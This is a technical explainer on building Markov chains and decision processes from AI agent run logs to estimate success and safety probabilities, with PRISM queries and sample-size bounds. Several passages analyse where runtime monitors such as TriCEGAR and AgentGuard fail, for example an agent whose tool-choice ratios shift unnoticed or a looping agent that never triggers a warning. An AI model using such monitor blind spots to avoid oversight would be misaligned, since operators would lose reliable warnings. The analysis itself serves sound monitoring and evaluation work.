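Smoothing pulls all the outcomes of a state toward equal probability, so it raises the estimated chance of rare successes as well as rare failures and should not be treated as a safety margin. If failure was the only outcome in those four visits, the same rule would reduce its estimated probability from 100% to 45%. As a precaution, the team can compute the final answer with two or three different smoothing constants. If the answer changes much, it depends on the imaginary visits, and the team needs more runs or fewer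 states.

The error from smoothing can also build up over a long run. Wang and colleagues' driving software records a state every tenth of a second, and in the chains they learned, the car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time. Suppose the log has 3,000 visits to one of these states, or five minutes of driving, without a collision. Adding one imaginary collision creates a risk of about 1 in 3,000 per visit, which grows to 18% over a minute, or 600 visits. For driving, Wang and colleagues returned to raw frequencies, because guaranteeing the accuracy of a smoothed chain would have taken an impractical number of runs. This again makes a collision impossible in the model if the log has none.

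### Runs cut off before they end

The 200 runs above all ended in success or failure. When a step limit or a server failure cuts a run off, TraceToChain counts the moves the run made but does not count it as a success or a failure.

This is a good rule if the interruption had nothing to do with how the run was going. A server failure cuts off promising and hopeless runs alike, so the moves before it are as informative as any others. But a step limit mainly cuts off runs that are stuck.

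Suppose the team logs 20 more runs. In each, the agent writes a patch in its first step, stays in "patch, tests fail" for 20 more steps and then hits the limit. These runs add 400 stays to that state, so the frequencies there change from 50%, 37.5% and 12.5% to 75%, 18.75% and 6.25%, but the ratio of passing to failing is still three to one. The chain models the stuck runs as slow runs that will eventually leave the state in the usual proportions. Its eventual success rate therefore rises slightly, from 65.0% to 65.7%, although only 130 of the 220 runs (59%) succeeded.

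*Measuring the Unmeasurable* warns that leaving out the missing endings can make the estimated exit probabilities "conservative" when many runs are cut off. It considers the effect small in its own case study, where fewer than 10% of runs were cut off. In the example the share is 9%, yet the gap between 59% and 65.7% is already large. The lower exit probabilities also aren't cautious in every sense, because the chance of failing at each step has halved. Whether 65.7% is too high depends on what the 20 stuck runs would have done with more time, which the log doesn't show. The team could find out by rerunning a few of those tasks with a much higher limit.

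Alternatively, each cut-off run can be counted as a failure, which brings the chain's success rate back to 59%. However, the chain's transition probabilities don't depend on how many steps a run has taken. The chain would therefore spread these 20 failures over all visits to "patch, tests fail", and a run could hit the step limit on its third step. If the question involves the limit, it is usually cleaner to leave these endings out of the counts and query the probability of success within the limit (a step-bounded reliability). This still relies on the Markov property.

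### Averaging over tools or leaving the choice open

So far the counts have ignored which tool the agent used. Suppose it has two ways to continue from "patch, tests fail", editing the patch or rewriting it from scratch, and the 400 visits divide like this:

| Tool | Uses | Stayed | Tests pass | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 300 | 140 | 140 | 20 |
| Rewrite | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Both | 400 | 200 | 150 | 50 |

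A Markov chain uses only the bottom row. The 37.5% chance of reaching "tests pass" in that row is the average of 46.7% for editing and 10% for rewriting, weighted by how often this agent chose each tool. ProbGuard and TraceToChain both build this kind of chain.

A Markov decision process keeps the two upper rows separate. For each state s, tool a and next state s′, TriCEGAR estimates the transition probability by dividing the number of times a led from s to s′ by the number of times the agent used a in s. The model assigns no probability to the choice between tools. Koohestani and colleagues say this choice represents uncertainty about how the deployed agent selects its tools, while the probabilities represent the uncertain results of using them.

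The log does show how often the agent chose each tool, and it chose to edit in 75% of the visits. Using these shares as a policy turns the MDP back into a Markov chain, which *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) calls the induced chain. If the probabilities are estimated as raw frequencies, this is the same chain as in the first table, with a success rate of 65%. A team that wants to predict how its current agent will perform should query this chain.

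The MDP can be used to calculate what would happen if the agent chose differently. Assuming the agent has only one tool in each of the other states, it would succeed in 77% of runs if it always edited and in 20% if it always rewrote. A model checker would return these as the highest and lowest success probabilities. Volk and colleagues show a similar gap between strategies in their board game, in which players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. A player following the best strategy for winning picks all the cherries in time with probability 77%, compared with 91% for the best strategy for picking cherries.

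The team still can't use the 77% to predict what would happen if it removed the rewriting tool. The agent may rewrite mainly when its patch is hopeless, and editing would probably work less well in those cases than in the 300 where the agent chose it. The model uses the same probabilities for every visit to "patch, tests fail", so it would overestimate how well editing works in the harder cases. To find out, the team would need to run the agent without the rewriting tool.

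Leaving the choice of tool open also affects TriCEGAR's anomaly detector. The detector multiplies the probabilities of the tool calls' results, but leaves out the probability of choosing each tool. An agent that suddenly writes ten times as many files as it reads can therefore look normal, as long as each read and write has its usual result. Koohestani and colleagues blamed overly general states for their false alarms about the ratio of reading to writing. The missing choice probabilities may also contribute, because that ratio depends on which tools the agent chooses.

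### What the maximum and minimum describe

TriCEGAR's prototype uses Storm to compute the maximum probability of success and the minimum probability of failure. Koohestani and colleagues write that such maxima and minima can serve as "conservative risk indicators" and suggest warning the operator when the minimum probability of failure exceeds a threshold.

The maximum probability of success and the minimum probability of failure are both optimistic, because they describe the best policy rather than the logged agent. In the example, they are 77% and 23%, but the logged agent fails in 35% of its runs. An operator who compared the minimum probability of failure with a warning threshold of 30% would get no warning. The minimum probability of success (20%) and the maximum probability of failure (80%) are the cautious numbers.

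A warning based on the minimum failure probability is conservative in one sense. If even the best choices lead to failure 40% of the time, every policy fails at least that often in the model, and the operator has good reason to act. Such a monitor would raise few false alarms about the agent's choices if the estimated probabilities are right. But the absence of a warning is very weak evidence that the agent will succeed, because the agent may not make the best choices.

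The minimum can even be zero for an agent that often fails. Suppose 100 of the 200 stays in "no patch" were code searches, and no search ever led to another state. A policy that searches forever never fails, so the minimum probability of failure is 0 and the warning can't go off at any threshold. This policy never succeeds either, so the minimum probability of success is also 0, while the maximum probability of failure is still 80%. TriCEGAR's example definition of failure includes exceeding a budget, but including it only helps if the states record how much of the budget the agent has used.

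The cautious pair has the opposite weakness. A minimum success probability of 0 would describe an agent that searches forever, and no team would deploy one. These numbers are useful when a team knows little about how the agent will choose, for example just after changing its language model. Otherwise the induced chain describes the agent better.

### Tools with few recorded uses

An MDP also needs more data than a chain because it has a separate set of probabilities for each tool in each state. With RepairAgent's 14 tools, a state could have 14 sets instead of one, and some would be estimated from only a handful of uses.

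Taking a maximum over such estimates makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent can finish its task with tool A, which succeeded in 60 of 99 attempts, or tool B, which succeeded in its only attempt. The raw frequencies are 61% and 100%, so the best policy in the model is always to use tool B. The model checker therefore computes a maximum success probability of 1 from a single attempt, although 61 of the 100 attempts across both tools succeeded.

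The highest of several noisy estimates is, on average, at least as high as the highest of their expected values, a problem known as the optimizer's curse or maximization bias (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). The highest estimate tends to belong to a lucky option. For example, if ten tools each succeed half of the time and the agent has tried each one four times, there is a 48% chance that at least one of them has a perfect record. The minimum probability of failure is too low for the same reason. The minimum probability of success also tends to be too low, but this error is on the cautious side.

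Smoothing doesn't reliably solve the problem. If the only outcomes are success and failure, adding one to each count gives 60% for tool A and 67% for tool B, so the maximum still comes from tool B. With seven outcomes, the estimates are 58% and 25%, and the maximum comes from tool A. The choice of tool therefore depends on the number of outcomes in the model, which has no bearing on which tool is better.

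A team can leave out any tool with fewer than a set number of recorded uses in a state, though this also excludes good tools that the agent has hardly tried. It can also give Storm a range for each probability, which makes the model an interval MDP. Volk and colleagues demonstrate this by letting the probability of each face of the die vary between 5/36 and 7/36 instead of fixing it at 1/6. With the fixed die, the best strategy wins 63% of the time. With the ranges, it wins 80% of the time if the probabilities take their most favorable values and 43% if they take their least favorable ones. They note that this small change in the die matters much more than the player's strategy.

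The unfavorable reading is the useful one for agents. Tool B's single success is compatible with almost any success rate, so its range would extend nearly from 0% to 100%, while tool A's would stay fairly close to 61%. Storm would then use the bottom of tool B's range and select tool A. The width of each range depends on the number of recorded uses and the confidence the team wants.

### AgentGuard's learning during operation

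The rules above work on a finished log, but Koohestani's AgentGuard updates its counts while the agent is running. The developer lists the states, actions and properties in a configuration file and adds a function call that reports each transition to a queue. A background thread reads the queue, updates the probabilities from the observed frequencies, and periodically translates the MDP into PRISM's language for Storm to check. It prints the results and can call a function of the developer's choice when a result crosses a threshold.

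Updating the estimates is useful because the agent and its environment may change after release. But estimates based on a running total change slowly once the total is large. If the agent in the first table began to fail on half of its visits to "patch, tests fail", 40 more visits would raise the estimated failure probability there only from 12.5% to 16%. Early estimates are too sensitive to single results, because after the first use of a tool its one observed result has an estimated probability of 1. Koohestani mentions learning algorithms for changing environments, but describes the learner in AgentGuard only as maintaining observed frequencies.

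Koohestani uses RepairAgent as the demonstration, under the heading "Motivating Example". After forming a hypothesis about the bug, the agent reportedly searches the code base with probability 75% and looks for similar function calls with probability 25%, but Koohestani gives no counts to support these numbers. Like the 75% for editing above, they are also frequencies of the agent's choices. An MDP leaves those frequencies open, so they would belong in the induced chain.

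The suggested queries have the same problem as TriCEGAR's. One is the maximum probability of success, as a forecast of whether the agent will fix the bug. Another is the minimum expected number of cycles to completion, where a very high value should reveal a loop. Suppose a repair agent spends nine steps out of ten rereading files to no effect, and otherwise tries a fix that ends the run half of the time. Its runs last 20 steps on average, but the minimum expected number is 2, because the fastest policy never rereads anything. The query would not reveal the loop. A third query is the maximum probability that the agent never writes a fix, which is 1 in any model where it could go on searching forever. On the induced chain, all three queries would describe the agent's actual behavior.

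Koohestani concludes that the implementation shows the approach is feasible, and refers readers to a replication package for the application to RepairAgent. The paper does not report how many bugs or runs the model was learned from or how much delay checking adds, and it does not compare a predicted success rate with an observed one. Koohestani warns that rechecking the whole model could take a lot of computation for complex agents. The version in the proceedings of a 2025 software engineering workshop has the same example and no further measurements. AgentGuard is therefore evidence that a program can log, count and call Storm alongside a working agent, but the accuracy of the resulting probabilities remains untested.

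## Asking for success, failure and step budgets

The table for the coding agent's 200 logged runs is short enough to type into PRISM by hand. In the model below, the variable `s` is the current state, and each line starting with `[]` lists the moves out of a state with their raw frequencies:

```
dtmc

module agent
  // 0 no patch; 1 patch, tests fail; 2 tests pass; 3 success; 4 failure
  s : [0..4] init 0;
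  [] s=0 -> 200/400 : (s'=0) + 180/400 : (s'=1) + 20/400 : (s'=4);
  [] s=1 -> 200/400 : (s'=1) + 150/400 : (s'=2) + 50/400 : (s'=4);
  [] s=2 -> 130/150 : (s'=3) + 20/150 : (s'=1);
  [] s>=3 -> (s'=s);
endmodule

label "tests_fail" = s=1;
label "tests_pass" = s=2;
label "success" = s=3;
label "failure" = s=4;
label "done" = s>=3;

rewards "steps"
  s<3 : 1;
endrewards
```

The line for `s>=3` makes success and failure absorbing. The `rewards` block adds 1 for every step taken before the run ends. In PRISM, "reward" and "cost" mean the same thing. Storm accepts queries written in an "extended subset" of PRISM's property language, so the same model and queries work in both programs.

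### The main queries

| Question | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the agent to succeed eventually? | `P=? [ F "success" ]` | 65% |
| How likely is it to succeed within ten steps? | `P=? [ F<=10 "success" ]` | 62.7% |
| How likely is it never to fail? | `P=? [ G !"failure" ]` | 65% |
| How many steps does a run take on average? | `R{"steps"}=? [ F "done" ]` | 4.75 |

The third query is the usual form of a safety question, with "failure" in place of a label such as "unsafe". Its answer is always one minus the probability of ever reaching the labelled state. That equals the first query's answer here only because every run in this chain eventually ends.

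Step limits also affect the two questions differently. The agent has a 71% probability of avoiding failure for its first five steps, made up of a 41% probability that it has succeeded by then and a 30% probability that it is still running. The probability of avoiding failure can only fall as the limit grows, so it means little unless the limit is reported with it.

In ProbGuard, Wang and colleagues first write the safety requirement as AG ¬unsafe, which means that no possible path reaches an unsafe state. A single path to such a state makes the formula false, however unlikely the path is, and smoothing creates such paths wherever the expert has not ruled them out. They therefore use the formula only to define what counts as safe, and use PRISM to compute the probability of never reaching an unsafe state, `P=? [ G !"unsafe" ]`.

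A query can also contain a threshold. `P>=0.6 [ F<=10 "success" ]` is true for the coding agent, and the same query with 0.63 is false, although 200 runs are too few to distinguish 62.7% from 63%. *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* (Bazille, Genest and colleagues, 2020) leaves PCTL out of its accuracy guarantees because a tiny error in one transition probability can make a true formula false. With estimated probabilities, it is better to query the probability itself and compare it with the threshold afterward.

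Replacing "done" with "success" in the query for expected steps makes PRISM return infinity. According to PRISM's *Reward-based properties*, the expected reward is infinite whenever the probability of reaching the target is below 1, and 35% of this agent's runs never reach success. PRISM's developers chose this convention because a run that never reaches its target would usually keep accumulating reward. In an MDP, the same convention makes the maximum expected number of steps infinite if any policy could search forever, even if the logged agent always stopped.

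Budgets often limit money or tool calls rather than steps. Storm can bound any accumulated reward. Volk and colleagues use this to plot the chance of winning their board game within a given number of rounds. For the coding agent, a second reward could add 1 for every step spent in "patch, tests fail". Storm would then compute a 45% chance of success with at most two such steps.

Both programs can also compute conditional probabilities. Dividing `P=? [ F<=5 "success" ]` by `P=? [ F "success" ]` shows that 63% of the successes in the model come within five steps. PRISM's *The P operator* includes a similar ratio as an example. Such a ratio is a conditional probability only if the first event can't happen without the second. Storm has a notation for the general case, and `P=? [ F "tests_pass" || F "failure" ]` gives the share of failed runs that passed the tests at some point, which is 7% here.

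### Solving the chain by hand

Let a, b and c be the probabilities of eventual success from "no patch", "patch, tests fail" and "tests pass". Each one is an average over the possible next states, in which success counts as 1 and failure as 0:

- a = 0.5a + 0.45b
- b = 0.5b + 0.375c
- c = 130/150 + (20/150)b

The second equation gives b = 0.75c. Substituting this into the third gives c = 130/150 + 0.1c, so c = 0.963 and b = 0.722. The first equation then gives a = 0.9b = 0.65.

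By default, PRISM reports only the value for the initial state, which is a. A runtime monitor also needs b and c because it evaluates runs that are already under way. The print filter `filter(print, P=? [ F "success" ], s<3)` prints all three. Storm computes a value for every state even without a filter.

For a step limit, the same averages apply one step at a time. The probability of success within d steps from a state is the average, over the possible next states, of the probability of success within d − 1 steps from there. From "tests pass" with one step left, it is 86.7%. From "patch, tests fail" with two steps left, it is 0.375 × 86.7% = 32.5%. Continuing in this way gives:

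| Steps left | No patch | Patch, tests fail | Tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 86.7% |
| 2 | 0% | 32.5% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 48.8% | 91.0% |
| 4 | 29.3% | 58.5% | 93.2% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 64.2% | 94.5% |
| 10 | 62.7% | 71.7% | 96.2% |
| No limit | 65.0% | 72.2% | 96.3% |

The first column shows how the chance of success depends on the step limit, which a pass rate alone doesn't show. Raising the limit from five steps to ten adds about 22 percentage points, and removing it adds only another 2.3. The other columns can help an operator decide whether to let a run continue. With two steps left, a run whose tests pass is very likely to succeed, but a run that still has no patch can't succeed.

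### Why eventual success repeats the observed rate

A chain built from the raw frequencies of complete runs with the same starting state always reproduces their success rate, here 130 of 200, even if the agent's behavior violates the Markov property.

The proof only requires counting visits. Each visit to a state is either the start of a run or the result of a move from some state. For every state j that is not an ending,

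visits to j = runs starting in j + Σᵢ (visits to i) × pᵢⱼ.

This holds exactly in the log, because pᵢⱼ is the number of moves from i to j divided by the number of visits to i. Dividing both sides by the number of runs gives a set of equations for the average number of visits per run. The expected numbers of visits in the chain satisfy the same equations. Every logged run ends, so every state in the chain can lead to an ending, which means the equations have only one solution. The chain's expected visits therefore equal the logged averages, which are 2 for "no patch", 2 for "patch, tests fail" and 0.75 for "tests pass".

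To get the chain's probability of success, multiply the expected number of visits to each state by the probability that the next step from it is success, then add the results. Only "tests pass" can lead directly to success, so the probability is 150/200 × 130/150 = 130/200. With more states, each state's visit count cancels as the 150 does here, leaving the number of successes divided by the number of runs.

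Bazille and colleagues proved a version of this result for runs that end when they reach a failure state or return to the start. Their proof replaces the log with another set of runs that has the same transition frequencies, but in which the state after a visit does not depend on the state before it. They note that the equality they prove for every state of this substitute log does not hold in general for the original.

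The expected number of steps matches the log for the same reason. It is the sum of the expected visits, or 950 logged steps divided by 200 runs. The other answers depend on how the logged steps were distributed among the runs, which the transition counts don't record. Suppose the 200 runs went like this:

- All 200 runs spent two steps in "no patch", and 20 of them then failed.
- 130 runs spent one step in "patch, tests fail", one in "tests pass", and succeeded.
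- 30 runs spent five steps in a row in "patch, tests fail" and then failed.
- 20 runs spent six steps in "patch, tests fail", with one visit to "tests pass" in between, and then failed.

These runs produce exactly the transition counts in the agent's table, so PRISM would give exactly the same answers for them. But many of those answers would be wrong:

| Quantity | Chain | These 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
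| Eventual success | 65% | 65% |
| Average steps per run | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Success within 3 steps | 14.6% | 0% |
| Success within 5 steps | 41% | 65% |
| Runs that ever pass the tests | 67.5% | 75% |
| Failed runs that had passed the tests | 7% | 29% |
| Eventual success, per visit to "patch, tests fail" | 72.2% | 32.5% |
| Eventual success, per visit to "tests pass" | 96.3% | 86.7% |

In this log, a run that stays in "patch, tests fail" for a second step always fails. The chain still assigns such a run a 72.2% chance of success, because it uses the same probabilities for every visit to that state. An operator who trusted this number would let every stuck run continue.

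The match at 65% therefore can't validate a model, and the chain does no better than simple counting for this question. A team could compare the 65% with the success rate of new runs, but that would amount to comparing the old success rate with the new one.

Smoothing can break the exact match. Adding one to the count of each of the five outcomes in every state lowers the computed success rate to 64.2%, and the difference comes entirely from the added counts. Cut-off runs also break the match, as in the earlier example with 20 stuck runs.

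The same caution applies to safety questions. The computed probability that an unsafe event ever happens equals its observed frequency if the event ends the run, but the two may differ if the run can continue afterward, as they do for "ever passes the tests" in the table. An engineer who only wants to know how often an event happened should count the runs that contain it.

Counting runs in the log also shows how often the agent succeeds within a given number of steps, as long as the log covers that many steps of each run. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses this count as the baseline for its chains. A chain becomes useful for step budgets longer than the logged runs, for runs already in progress, and for untried changes to the agent. These uses all depend on the Markov property.

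### The fundamental matrix

TraceToChain computes the same probabilities with matrices, which is more convenient when there are many states. Let Q be the table of probabilities for moves between the intermediate states, and let R₊ be the list of probabilities of succeeding at the next step. For the coding agent, R₊ is (0, 0, 0.867). The fundamental matrix is

N = (I − Q)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. Each entry of N is the expected number of visits to one state, including the starting visit, for a run that starts in another (or the same) state:

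| Start | No patch | Patch, tests fail | Tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 2 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Patch, tests fail | 0 | 2.22 | 0.83 |
| Tests pass | 0 | 0.30 | 1.11 |

Multiplying N by R₊ gives the probability of eventual success from each state. From "no patch", it is 0.75 × 0.867 = 0.65. The probability of success within d steps is

R(d) = e₀ᵀ (I − Qᵈ) N R₊,

where e₀ᵀ is a row with a 1 for the starting state and 0 for the others. The formula comes from adding up all the times at which a run could succeed. Qᵗ contains the probabilities of being in each intermediate state after t steps, so e₀ᵀ Qᵗ R₊ is the probability of succeeding at step t + 1. The sum I + Q + … + Qᵈ⁻¹ equals (I − Qᵈ)N. As d grows, Qᵈ shrinks to zero and R(d) approaches the eventual success rate.

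*Measuring the Unmeasurable* checked the formula for eventual success on 500 random chains at each of five sizes, from 5 to 500 states. It compared each result with 100,000 simulated runs, and all the errors were below its 5% threshold. Because the simulated runs came from the same chains, the comparison confirms the arithmetic but provides no evidence about agents.

The largest eigenvalue of Q determines how quickly extra steps stop helping. For the coding agent it is 0.585, so once the step limit is fairly high, each additional step leaves about 59% of the remaining gap between the success rate and its final value. After 12 steps, the success rate is within one percentage point of that value. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses the eigenvalue to derive a step budget that is guaranteed to bring the success rate within a chosen distance of its final value.

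If the curve of success rates rises slowly at first and then faster, the agent probably has to get past some barrier before it can succeed. The coding agent can't succeed in its first two steps because it has to write a patch and pass the tests first. After that, each step adds no more to the success rate than the one before.

### The effect of changing one transition

Engineers often want to know which part of an agent to improve. Suppose a change to the agent alters Q to Q + εΔ, where Δ describes which probabilities change and ε is the size of the change. The first-order estimate of its effect on eventual success is

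ε e₀ᵀ N Δ N R₊.

The first N is the expected number of visits to the changed state. The product N R₊ on the right is the chance of success from the new destination. The effect is roughly the expected number of visits, times the probability moved, times the difference in success rates between the new and old destinations.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives the example of a fallback tool that sends failed tool calls back to planning. For the coding agent, a similar tool might turn some failures in "patch, tests fail" into another attempt, lowering the failure probability there from 12.5% to 7.5%. A run makes two visits to this state on average, and the chance of success from it is 0.722, so the estimate is 2 × 0.05 × 0.722, or 7.2 percentage points. Three possible improvements compare as follows:

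| Change of 5 percentage points | Estimated gain | Exact gain |
|---|---|---|
| "No patch": stay instead of failing | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| "Patch, tests fail": stay instead of failing | 7.2 | 8.1 |
| "Tests pass": succeed instead of going back | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The formula underestimates the first two gains because runs that avoid failure return to the improved state and benefit again. The third change also alters R₊, which the published formula holds fixed, so the formula needs an extra term for that change. The version in words covers both cases if success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

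The estimate has a guaranteed upper bound on the size of the change, but the bound is too loose to be useful here. For the tool in "patch, tests fail", the bound's leading term alone is 98 percentage points, while the exact gain is 8.1. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends using such calculations to choose which changes to test in a new benchmark run.

With a model this small, an engineer can edit one line and use PRISM to compute the exact answer. In a larger model, the formula saves work because one matrix N is enough to rank every possible change. Both methods assume that the change does not affect the rest of the agent's behavior.

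### Several attempts at the same task

If k attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability R, at least one succeeds with probability pass@k = 1 − (1 − R)ᵏ, and all k succeed with probability pass^k = Rᵏ.

For the coding agent with no step limit, R is 0.65, pass@5 is 99.5% and pass^5 is 11.6%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* presents both pass measures and the success rate for each step limit as views of the distribution of the time to success. But without a step limit, R is the observed success rate (apart from smoothing), so pass@5 and pass^5 can be calculated without the chain.

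The chain is more useful when attempts have a step limit, because R(d) can then replace R. With five steps per attempt, pass@5 falls to 92.8% and pass^5 to 1.2%. An engineer can also use the chain to compare ways of dividing ten steps. Two attempts of five steps each give a 65.1% chance of at least one success, while one attempt of ten steps gives 62.7%. Two shorter attempts are slightly better in this model, provided something can recognize which attempt succeeded.

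These figures hold only if attempts are independent. If some tasks are harder than others, repeated attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, which makes pass@k lower and pass^k higher than the formulas give.

### Turning a deadline into a reachability question

Some safety rules, such as ProbGuard's traffic rules, require a response within K steps whenever a trigger occurs. One requires a car critically close to a red light to stop within two control cycles, or 0.2 seconds. A state such as "red light ahead" doesn't record how much of this time has passed, so the chain's current state alone isn't enough to check the rule.

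Wang and colleagues' counter is a countdown automaton, which reads the label of each new state and tracks the deadline. It is idle until the trigger occurs without the response, and then starts counting down from K. A response makes it idle again, and a missed deadline sends it to a permanent violation state. They pair each state of the chain with each state of the automaton, and the rule becomes the query `P=? [ G !"viol" ]`.

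For the coding agent, an equivalent rule with K = 2 could be: "whenever a patch fails the tests, the tests must pass within two steps". Pairing the chain with the countdown splits "patch, tests fail" into two states:

| State | Next state |
|---|---|
| No patch, idle | 50% same; 45% "tests fail, 2 steps left"; 5% failure without a violation |
| Tests fail, 2 steps left | 37.5% tests pass; 50% "tests fail, 1 step left"; 12.5% violation |
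| Tests fail, 1 step left | 37.5% tests pass; 62.5% violation |
| Tests pass, idle | 86.7% success; 13.3% "tests fail, 2 steps left" |

A run that fails during the countdown goes to the violation state because it can no longer respond. (The automaton itself would wait for the deadline before signalling this, but the eventual probability is the same.)

The agent responds in time with probability 0.375 + 0.5 × 0.375 = 0.5625. It can still break the tests again later, which starts a new countdown. If v is the probability of never violating the rule from the start of a countdown, then

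v = 0.5625 × (0.867 + 0.133v),

which gives v = 0.527. From "no patch", 10% of runs fail before the rule ever applies and 90% start a countdown, so the probability of no violation is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.527, or 57.4%. The runs that fail early count as compliant, which is one reason to ask about success separately.

The ProbGuard paper's definition of the automaton contains an off-by-one error. The automaton counts down from K to 0 and signals a violation only if another step then passes without a response. With K = 2, a response three steps after the trigger still counts as on time. For the coding agent, this would raise the probability of no violation from 57.4% to 66.1%. If ProbGuard's code follows the printed definition, the car near the red light would have 0.3 seconds to stop instead of 0.2. The error hardly matters for a deadline of 100 cycles. Starting the countdown at K − 1 corrects it.

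An engineer can check a short countdown by writing the rule directly in LTL, which PRISM also accepts:

```
P=? [ G ("tests_fail" => ((X "tests_pass") | (X X "tests_pass"))) ]
```

This query on the original model should also return 57.4%. A rule with a deadline of 100 steps would need a hundred such terms, so a countdown is more practical there.

Both versions give the agent the same 37.5% chance of passing the tests on each step of the countdown. In the alternative log above, all 130 successful runs complied with the rule by passing the tests one step after first failing them, and all 50 runs that failed after writing a patch broke it. The 20 runs that never wrote a patch also complied, so the compliance rate was 75%, compared with the 57.4% computed from the same transition counts.

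## How many logged runs are enough

Suppose a team runs an agent 30 times and nothing unsafe happens. A chain built from raw frequencies then gives the unsafe event a probability of zero, but the true probability could be much higher. If the event occurs independently in each run with probability p, the chance of not seeing it in 30 runs is (1 − p)^30, which falls to 5% when p reaches 9.5%. At 95% confidence, the team can therefore rule out only values of p above 9.5%.

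| Runs without a failure | Highest failure probability compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

Questions about what eventually happens can be harder still. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Endless tossing will certainly produce heads if heads is possible, but no finite series of tails can show whether it is. Similarly, 1,000 failed searches could come from an agent that would search forever, or from one that finds the answer with probability 0.1% per search and so always succeeds eventually. Guarantees about eventual outcomes are therefore impossible in general, unless the engineer knows which moves are possible or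 a minimum probability for every possible move. A step limit makes the problem much smaller, because with 20 steps left, a 0.1% chance per step adds at most 2 percentage points to the probability of success.

### Counting runs for one question

If every run ends, engineers can avoid the coin problem by counting how many runs end each way. A PAC bound gives the number of runs needed for a chosen error ε and a chosen risk δ of exceeding that error. Bazille and colleagues prove two such bounds for chains learned from logs, one of which covers a single reachability probability from the start of a run, such as the probability of eventual failure.

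To derive the number of runs, record 1 for each run that reaches the state in question and 0 for each run that doesn't. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the share of 1s among n independent runs differs from the true probability by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). The team wants this to be no more than δ:

2e^(−2nε²) ≤ δ, so n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.1 and a risk of 0.05, the formula gives 3.689/0.02 = 184.4, so 185 runs are enough. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula because a chain built from raw frequencies has the same rate of eventual success or failure as the log.

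Reducing the error from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the number of runs required from 738 to 18,445. Increasing confidence takes far fewer additional runs, since reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the number required only from 185 to 265. With the coding agent's 200 runs, the error is 9.6 percentage points, so its true success rate could be anywhere from 55% to 75%.

Bazille and colleagues use a formula they call the Chen bound, which requires fewer runs when the probability being estimated is close to 0 or 1. At these settings it requires up to 185 runs, but only about 77 if the probability estimated from the log is 5%. However, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, write that it is unclear how the Chen bound follows from the earlier literature and whether it is correct. Hoeffding's inequality avoids that doubt but always requires 185 runs.

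The Clopper–Pearson method is usually better than either. It uses the exact binomial distribution of the count, and it puts the coding agent's success rate between 58% and 72%. It helps most when events are rare. After 30 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure probability is 22% with a one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality and 9.5% with the exact calculation. Meggendorfer and colleagues found that better intervals, combined with knowledge of the model's structure, reduced the number of samples needed by up to a factor of about 100.

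### One guarantee for every question

The other guarantee holds simultaneously for every property that computation tree logic (CTL) can express, such as reaching one set of states while staying inside another. It therefore covers even CTL properties that nobody had thought of when the log was made. Bazille and colleagues also prove that no finite log can give such a guarantee for every LTL formula.

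This guarantee needs far more data, because a small error in one transition probability can cause a large error in the answer. For example, an agent that succeeds with probability 10% at each step, fails with probability 10% and otherwise keeps working will eventually succeed half the time. If the probabilities estimated from the log are 9.5% and 10.5%, the chain's answer is 47.5%. A slower agent that succeeds and fails with probability 1% each also succeeds half the time. With the same half-point errors, the estimates are 0.5% and 1.5%, and the chain's answer falls to 25%.

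Bazille and colleagues measure this amplification with a conditioning factor. For a given target, the factor depends on the group of states from which a run could still reach the target but hasn't yet. A run leaves this group when it reaches the target or loses any chance of reaching it. The number ℓ is the fewest steps within which a run has a positive probability of leaving from every state in the group. The factor is ℓ divided by the smallest of these probabilities, and the error in the answer is at most the factor times the largest total error in any row of the table. The two agents leave the working state with probability 20% and 2% per step, so their factors are 5 and 50. The total error in the row is one percentage point, so the errors in their answers can be at most 5 and 50 points. The actual errors, 2.5 and 25 points, are half as large.

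A chain that leaves a state once in ten million steps has a factor of about ten million. The number of visits needed grows with the square of the factor, because doubling the factor halves the permitted error, and halving the error quadruples the data needed. Each state needs (1.1 × B)² times as many visits as it would take to estimate its own transition probabilities to within ε, where B is the largest factor for any target. The 1.1 allows for smoothing, which may increase the error by up to a tenth.

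For the coding agent, B is 20, because a run in "no patch" has a 5% chance per step of leaving the group of states that can still succeed. The multiplier is therefore 22², or 484. With the 5% risk divided among three states, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 240 visits, which the multiplier raises to about 116,000. A run visits "tests pass" 0.75 times on average, so the team would need about 155,000 runs, compared with 185 for a single question about eventual success. The team would also have to know in advance which moves are possible.

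The penalty can be much smaller. Bazille and colleagues built five small test systems. On four of them, the guarantee for all CTL properties took only 4.3 to 7 times as many observed steps as the guarantee for one property. The fifth had a very rare state and took far more. They also repeated the learning 1,000 times on each of two three-state systems and compared the learned failure probability with the true one. The error stayed below 0.1 in 999 repetitions on one system and 995 on the other, although the guarantee required only 950.

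### ProbGuard's bound and its 30 traces

Wang and colleagues calculate both requirements for ProbGuard, with an error of 0.1 and a risk of 0.05. For household agents, they report a factor between 1 and 481, and say the guarantee on all properties needs 530 to 100,000 traces. The figure of 100,000 looks too low. With a factor of 481, their formula gives at least 12 million visits to each state. If 481 and 100,000 describe the same case, each trace would have to visit every state more than 120 times, which is implausible for tasks such as opening a cupboard and putting something inside.

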